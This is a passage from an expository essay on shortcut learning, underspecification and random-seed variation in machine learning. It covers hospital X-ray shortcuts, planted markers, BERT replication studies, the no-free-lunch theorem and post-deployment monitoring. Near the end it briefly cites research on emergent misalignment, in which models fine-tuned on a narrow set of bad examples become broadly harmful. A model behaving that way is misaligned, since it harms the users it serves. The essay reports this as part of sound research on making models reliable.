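The next step is to measure how predictive each shortcut is, how easily a network can learn it and how much it varies between sites. In an invented example, hospitals A and B each contribute 10,000 X-rays, and each hospital's images carry its own marker. Pneumonia is present in 3,000 images from A and 500 from B. A model that reads only the marker gets an AUC of 0.72 on the pooled images and 0.50 within either hospital. A second model reads the lungs well enough for an AUC of 0.80 within each hospital. If its scores follow bell curves, also reading the marker raises its pooled AUC to about 0.86. A developer who selects by pooled held-out AUC would therefore choose the version that uses the marker. Using the marker does not raise the AUC within either hospital, which the developer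 can calculate from the same data.

In this idealized example, the marker indicates only how common pneumonia is at each hospital. At a third hospital with A's kind of marker but B's pneumonia rate, the model would overstate every patient's odds of pneumonia about eightfold. A real network may also learn less about lungs because the marker is available, which would also make its ranking of patients less accurate.

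The developer can measure how easily a network learns the marker by training one small network to recognize the hospital and another to recognize pneumonia, then comparing their progress. Variation between sites is harder to judge from two hospitals. The marker never changes within each hospital, so the data contain no direct evidence of what happens when an image lacks its hospital's usual marker.

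### Matching the shortcut to known failures

The developer can use these measurements to predict how candidate algorithms will treat the marker. ERM will probably use the marker, because it improves predictions on the pooled data and is probably simpler than the signs of pneumonia. ERM will probably not rely on the marker alone, because the marker predicts poorly for the 7,000 healthy patients at A and the 500 pneumonia patients at B.

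A developer can work out beforehand that invariant risk minimization (IRM) favours keeping the shortcut in this case, even though having data from two environments makes it look suitable. IRM's constraint is satisfied by a classifier that is optimal at both hospitals, and a classifier can achieve this by using the lungs along with the marker to adjust for each hospital's share of pneumonia. Without the marker, it would have to use a single adjustment, which can't be right for both hospitals.

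Group subsampling would keep 500 images for each combination of hospital and diagnosis. The marker would then carry no information about pneumonia, but 90% of the images would be lost. Last-layer retraining would lose fewer images, but it works only if the earlier layers learn to recognize pneumonia. Covering the marker would lose no images, but the network might still recognize the hospital from the scanner's image quality. The developer can test this by training a network to identify the hospital from the covered images. If that network is right much more than half the time, covering the marker is not enough.

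More than one failure mode may apply. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that classifiers can fail in several ways under spurious correlations, even in the simplest tasks, and they leave open whether one remedy can address every failure mode. Their upper bounds show that, in those tasks, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent does not rely on the spurious feature when there is neither geometric nor statistical skew. This supports subsampling, which reduces both skews, if enough images remain afterward.

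### Planting a shortcut

Such predictions rarely give the size of an effect, so the developer must still compare the remaining candidates by experiment. Planting a shortcut makes this possible without data from a new hospital. The developer adds an artificial marker to X-rays from one hospital, so that it matches the diagnosis about as often as the suspected shortcut does, and trains every candidate on the altered images. The developer then tests the candidates on images in which the marker is independent of the diagnosis or its association with the diagnosis is reversed.

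Planting the marker also solves the problem of tiny validation groups, because the developer knows which images have it and can create as many exceptions as there are X-rays. If a model is right on 70% of a group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 32 percentage points with two images and less than 5 with 100.

Delzer and Bender's watermark was a planted shortcut, which can be compared with the hospital colours in their tissue images. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over groups. "Both classes" means that the shortcut matched both labels 98% of the time, and "one class" means that it was tied to only one label. CFKD alters images until the model changes its answer, and an expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data. A network trained on unbiased data served as the expert.

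| Method | Watermark, both classes | Watermark, one class | Hospital colour, both classes | Hospital colour, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, uncorrected | 51.3 | 59.4 | 55.3 | 75.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | 57.5 | 58.2 | 63.2 | 81.8 |
| Group DRO | 56.3 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 81.0 |
| CFKD | 79.6 | 86.6 | 78.7 | 75.4 |

A developer who had tested only the watermark would have chosen CFKD, which did best there by a wide margin. CFKD was also the right choice when hospital colours were tied to both classes, but it was useless when they were tied to one, and last-layer retraining did best in that case. (Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage throughout, because Delzer and Bender refitted the layer on as few as 32 images that the network had already seen in training.) The planted shortcut therefore has to resemble the suspected one in both its appearance and how it is tied to the labels.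 For the X-rays, this means a small token in the right place, with a similar imbalance between diagnoses.

Each candidate should be a complete training procedure, including its learning rate, stopping rule and selection rule. The developer should also run each procedure several times, since the results can differ between runs.

### Automating the choice

Jiang and Teney (*OOD-Chameleon*, 2024) trained a model to choose a learning algorithm from measurements of the data set alone. These include the number of examples, the imbalance of labels and attributes, how easily a network can learn the spurious feature, and the share of examples in which label and attribute agree. (In the two-hospital example, that share is 62.5%, where 50% means no association.) To create training data for the selector, they resampled existing data sets into many new ones with different mixtures of distribution shifts.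 They trained models on each with five algorithms: ERM, group DRO, oversampling, undersampling and logit adjustment, which requires larger margins for minority groups. They labeled an algorithm suitable for a data set if its worst-group error was within five points of the lowest.

For data sets it had not seen, the selector chose algorithms that gave a lower worst-group error than using any one of the five for every data set. This is the most direct evidence that a developer can measure the relevant conditions before training. However, the selector had labels for the spurious attribute in the main experiments, so someone had already identified it. Jiang and Teney also state that the selector is not guaranteed to choose well for shifts outside the range of its training data.

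An automated selector can also learn shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) demonstrated this for selectors that choose among a different kind of algorithm, one that searches for the input that minimizes a function. Some of these algorithms use only the order of the values they find. If three values change from 1, 2 and 10 to 1, 5 and 6, their order stays the same, so such an algorithm behaves exactly as before and a selector's prediction of its performance should not change.

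Tanaka and colleagues stretched the values in this way and tested a model that predicted which of two algorithms would win. Its R², the share of variation it explained, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to measurements that the stretching does not affect kept an R² of 0.45, and one using rank-based measurements kept 0.66. The rank-based model had scored worst on the original problems, so a developer choosing by ordinary held-out accuracy would have rejected it. Selectors of training algorithms could have the same weakness. A developer could test for it by changing something about the data set that should not affect which algorithm is best, then checking whether the recommendation stays the same.

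### Recording the choice

The last step is to choose an algorithm and write down why. For the X-ray model, the record would contain the suspected shortcuts, the measurements, the predicted failures, the results with the planted marker and the rule used to select the final model. It should also include the conditions that would invalidate the choice, such as use at a hospital with a new type of scanner. Cooper and colleagues' written assumption about hospital patients later let others see why the asthma pattern was dangerous.

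Some of this record may also serve a legal purpose, because Annex IV of the European Union's AI Act lists key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, as part of the technical documentation for high-risk systems. A developer who writes only that the chosen model had the highest validation accuracy gives a rationale but omits the assumption that the validation data resemble the conditions of use.

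In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) propose that companies in the United States be required to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before using one for decisions about employment, housing or credit. Many models can perform equally well on a task while using different features and affecting groups differently. When a model puts a protected group at a disadvantage, they argue, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. Under the proposal, a company defending a model with discriminatory effects would have to show that it had made this search. At the time of the article, no court had addressed whether companies had such a duty.

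Black and colleagues place the duty on developers because applicants rarely have the data or computing power to search for another model. The same reasoning applies to hospital patients, although the proposal does not cover medicine. But a search for models that rely less on shortcuts would be harder to enforce, because a lender can often measure unequal effects on its existing applicants, while the harm from a shortcut may appear only at a site for which nobody has data yet.

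### Recognizing the conditions in advance

The second premise is that a developer can tell whether a task has the conditions that trigger a failure. This holds when someone has identified the shortcut and can label it. The developer can then measure how strongly the shortcut is associated with the target label, estimate how easily a network will learn it, and test candidate algorithms on an imitation of the task. Jiang and Teney's results suggest that such measurements can help the developer choose a better algorithm.

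Known failure modes are a weak basis for choosing a model when nobody suspects the shortcut it uses. Held-out accuracy can hide such shortcuts, predictions based on unlabelled data are least reliable when spurious associations are strong, and detection software misses complex ones. Even when a shortcut is known, data from two hospitals may not be enough to predict its effect at a third. A developer planning wide deployment would often learn more from a few hundred labelled cases at a new site than from another comparison of algorithms on the old data.

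## Why the choice of algorithm does not settle how a model behaves

A developer chooses a training procedure, but patients and users deal with one particular model it produces. The fourth premise of the argument for choosing in advance is that the choice largely determines how that model behaves. The results on early stopping and learning rates have already weakened this premise, and it would be weaker still if specifying every setting of the procedure did not determine the model's behaviour.

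### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models whose expected loss on data like the training data is close to the minimum. This does harm when the models behave differently in the conditions of use, because developers can't use held-out data to distinguish them.

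A simple model of an epidemic shows how this happens. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and this rate is all that early data can reveal. The pairs β = 1.3, D = 1 and β = 0.4, D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3, so they fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

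1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD),

which is about 3% for the first pair and 40% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

Underspecification is different from a conflict between held-out accuracy and robustness. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show, in which case the model with the lowest held-out loss has to use them and every well-trained model will share the defect. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia data was also a conflict of this kind. Under pure underspecification, some model in F\* behaves well with no loss of held-out accuracy, but nothing in the pipeline selects for it. Retraining with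 a new random seed, which sets the starting weights, the order of the examples and other chance elements of training, helps to distinguish the two cases. A conflict should produce the same defect each time, whereas underspecification can produce different ones.

### Identical pipelines, different models

D'Amour and colleagues retrained several pipelines in this way and ran stress tests, which probe specific behaviours that ordinary held-out data do not check. One pipeline detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning varied more in AUC on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from the new camera. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four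 familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten networks differed more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain this for three of the four types tested. The fourth had a p-value of 0.03, which is unremarkable across four tests.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task. Their stress test measured how closely a model's association between women and professions followed the real share of women in those professions. The table includes 50 image networks for comparison.

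| Task | Held-out result | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition (50 models) | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: accuracy 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Similarity of two sentences (100 models) | Correlation with human scores 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with employment statistics 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to (100 models) | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with employment statistics 0.26 to 0.51 |

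Earlier research had compared different types of pronoun model and found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the random seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Held-out accuracy barely helped to identify the less stereotyped models (rank correlation 0.08). Models from the same pretraining run also tended to resemble one another, so a developer who downloads a pretrained model inherits the effects of someone else's random seed.

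### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples.

They then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to catch a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, where guessing would give 50%. But on passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", no copy got more than 4% right.

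A developer who had predicted that fine-tuned BERT would rely on shared words would have been right about passives for every copy, but right about swapped subjects only on average, because how far each copy relied on the shortcut there depended on the seed. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the copies that handled sentences with swapped subjects relatively well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, so they are distinct solutions rather than small variations on one.

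Smaller differences between runs are harder to interpret because a finite test set adds noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points would have remained with unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the trained models.

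### Searching for the other solutions

Changing the seed explores only a small part of F\*. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) deliberately searched for other members in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They trained several models together on the same data, with a penalty that pushed each pair to respond to different changes in the input. A second penalty kept those changes realistic, so the models couldn't satisfy the first by reacting to isolated pixels.

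One of the data sets consists of collages with four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one tile is enough to determine the label. All eight ERM models learned the digit, so even the best of them scored about 50%, the level of chance, when only one of the other three tiles was informative. With the two penalties and some further fine-tuning, a set of eight models contained a specialist for each tile, with accuracies of 99.7%, 90.9%, 81.4% and 67.4%. These are close to the accuracies of models trained directly on each tile.

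The ERM models agreed with each other because of simplicity bias, so consistent results across seeds are no evidence that a model uses the core feature.

Teney and colleagues also took the features of a network trained on the Camelyon tissue images and fitted new linear classifiers to them. ERM classifiers reached 68.4% accuracy on images from the test hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. The best classifier in each set of 12 trained with the penalties averaged 81.6%, but identifying it required labels from that hospital. Fewer than 1,000 labelled images would have been enough to identify it, since accuracy on a sample of that size almost perfectly matched accuracy on the rest.

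### Measurements on larger models

Few researchers repeat the training of large models, because each run is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons between repeated runs are rare, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lacked the computing power to use more than one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and data set. Existing measurements suggest that the problem persists.

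Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model containing a 2-billion-parameter language model six times from identical weights, so the seed affected little more than the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. The runs' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like the training data and by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. The best run on the first set was the worst on the second. With an 8-billion-parameter model and three seeds, the differences were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on more hours of more varied speech reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on fairness between groups of speakers.

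Pretraining the same model with a different random seed can also change how it generalizes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on questions about angles between cities, most models did well on held-out questions of the same kind (median accuracy 89%). Fine-tuning had not covered questions that combined the Americas with the rest of the world, and accuracy on these ranged from 7% to 50%. Ten public versions of the 410-million-parameter language model Pythia, also differing only in seed, scored between 30% and 54% on questions that required combining two facts learned separately.

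Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned the largest models in this group, which have 21 to 36 billion parameters, to reason in Greek. Three runs of one configuration scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek benchmark, a wider range than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Comparing algorithms on one run each can therefore mislead. With that much variation, detecting a difference of 6.3 points reliably would take about 11 runs per method. The variation is not underspecification in the strict sense, because the bad run can be identified by its benchmark score.

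It is unclear whether scale will eventually solve the problem. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Late in training, the larger ones became more alike across seeds, but on rare words they ended up differing more than they had before training. Exceptions to a spurious association are rare by definition, so agreement on common text gives little assurance that models will treat those exceptions alike.

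### The no-free-lunch theorem

A developer might hope for an algorithm that finds the right features on any data. The no-free-lunch theorem rules this out. Suppose that there are two possible labels and that k inputs are missing from the training set. There are 2ᵏ ways to label those inputs, and all of them are consistent with the training data. If every labelling f is equally likely, then any predictor h satisfies

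(1/2ᵏ) Σ acc(h, f) = 1/2,

where the sum runs over all labellings and acc(h, f) is the share of the missing inputs that h gets right. With three missing inputs there are eight labellings. Whatever h predicts, it gets three right under one of them, two under three, one under three and none under one, which averages 1.5 out of 3. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states the result for supervised learning in general: every learner averages 50% on unseen inputs over all two-class problems. If one algorithm beats another on some problems, it must lose to it on others, so no algorithm is best on every problem.

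The theorem leaves open whether one algorithm is better on the problems people actually have. Its uniform average gives a world in which a gull's label changes with the day of the week the same weight as ours. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that using this average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the labels already seen then carry no information about the rest. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), what matters in practice is how well an algorithm is aligned with the real distribution of problems. The optimizer experiments are consistent with this, since whether SGD or Muon did better depended on the data. One can therefore still choose an algorithm in advance, but the reasons for the choice must include something about the task.

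### What a choice in advance cannot cover

Developers cannot avoid a failure mode that nobody has documented. The causal discovery method NOTEARS appeared in 2018, and Reisach and colleagues explained its dependence on units of measurement in 2021, so until then its users had no published reason to avoid it. The safeguard is monitoring, which means comparing predictions with outcomes once the model is in use. Monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened, and sometimes much later. If a model predicts survival ten years after cancer treatment, the first outcomes arrive in ten years. Small failures are also hard to detect. If accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, it takes about 1,900 labelled cases for the drop to reach two standard errors. Monitoring can also give false reassurance. If doctors had ignored the pneumonia model and kept sending asthmatics to intensive care, its low risk estimates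 for them would have kept looking correct.

The trigger for a documented failure mode may be absent from the available data, like the marker at a third hospital, or no feasible computation may be able to find it. A model that declines to answer on unfamiliar inputs gives some protection. To recognize such inputs, a developer can train several models and see where they disagree. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of image networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and on 51% of photographs showing objects in unusual settings. But models that share a shortcut make the same mistake, as the 100 copies of BERT did on passive sentences. Familiar inputs can also be dangerous. The pneumonia records contained plenty of asthmatics, so a new patient's asthma would not have made the model abstain.

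Because training runs vary, developers need to stress-test the finished model. D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating a stress test result as a fact about one trained model, not about its architecture or algorithm, so developers have to repeat the tests after every retraining. The tests cover only the problems their designers thought of, and passing one is weak evidence that a model will pass another. Among the 100 BERT models D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated.

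### Lowering the odds

Choosing an algorithm in advance can still change the odds of failure, and several of the same studies support this. An algorithm and its data determine how likely each possible model is, and a better choice makes the models that fail less likely. In the three Greek runs, accuracy varied widely, but every run reasoned in Greek. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics problems with three seeds. Its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 61.8 to 71.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while its score for following instructions fell from 64.2 to 58.2, with a standard deviation of 2.3. In Ginjala and colleagues' speech model, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in one measure of the gap between ethnic groups, but a design choice, how strongly the model compresses audio, accounted for 88% of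 the variation in the gap between men and women.

There is also evidence that some failures hardly depend on chance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studied models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. Varying the learning schedule produced no run that fitted the examples equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere, so a developer in that position has to change the data.

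When the problem is underspecification, a developer can often constrain the model with little loss of performance. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained models to predict ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. A neural network and a set of boosted trees learned very different relations between cancer stage and survival, and both sometimes predicted better survival at a later stage. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should only ever raise or only ever lower survival, then built the answers into the boosted trees as constraints, which did not reduce performance. On the pneumonia data, by contrast, a rule that asthma may never lower the predicted risk would have reduced held-out accuracy. So the amount of performance lost to a constraint is a clue to whether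 a developer faces underspecification or a conflict.

A method chosen in advance can also make failures easier to see. When Yang and Park penalized changes to a model's internal features during fine-tuning, models with poor features could no longer fit the task by distorting those features. Accuracy on ordinary held-out questions then ranged from 10% to 86% and better predicted accuracy on the new combinations (correlation 0.67, up from 0.51). The penalty needs careful tuning, though, because one that is too rigid also harms good models.

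If an algorithm produces good models more often, developers need to train and test fewer of them. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models, or 5.4%, scored 30% or more on the new combinations. At that rate, a developer would have to train 54 models for a 95% chance of getting at least one that good. If another method produced such models half the time, five would be enough. In both cases the developer still needs a stress test to find the good model. The fourth premise therefore holds only in a weaker form: the choice of algorithm affects how likely a good model is, but testing has to establish whether a particular model is one.
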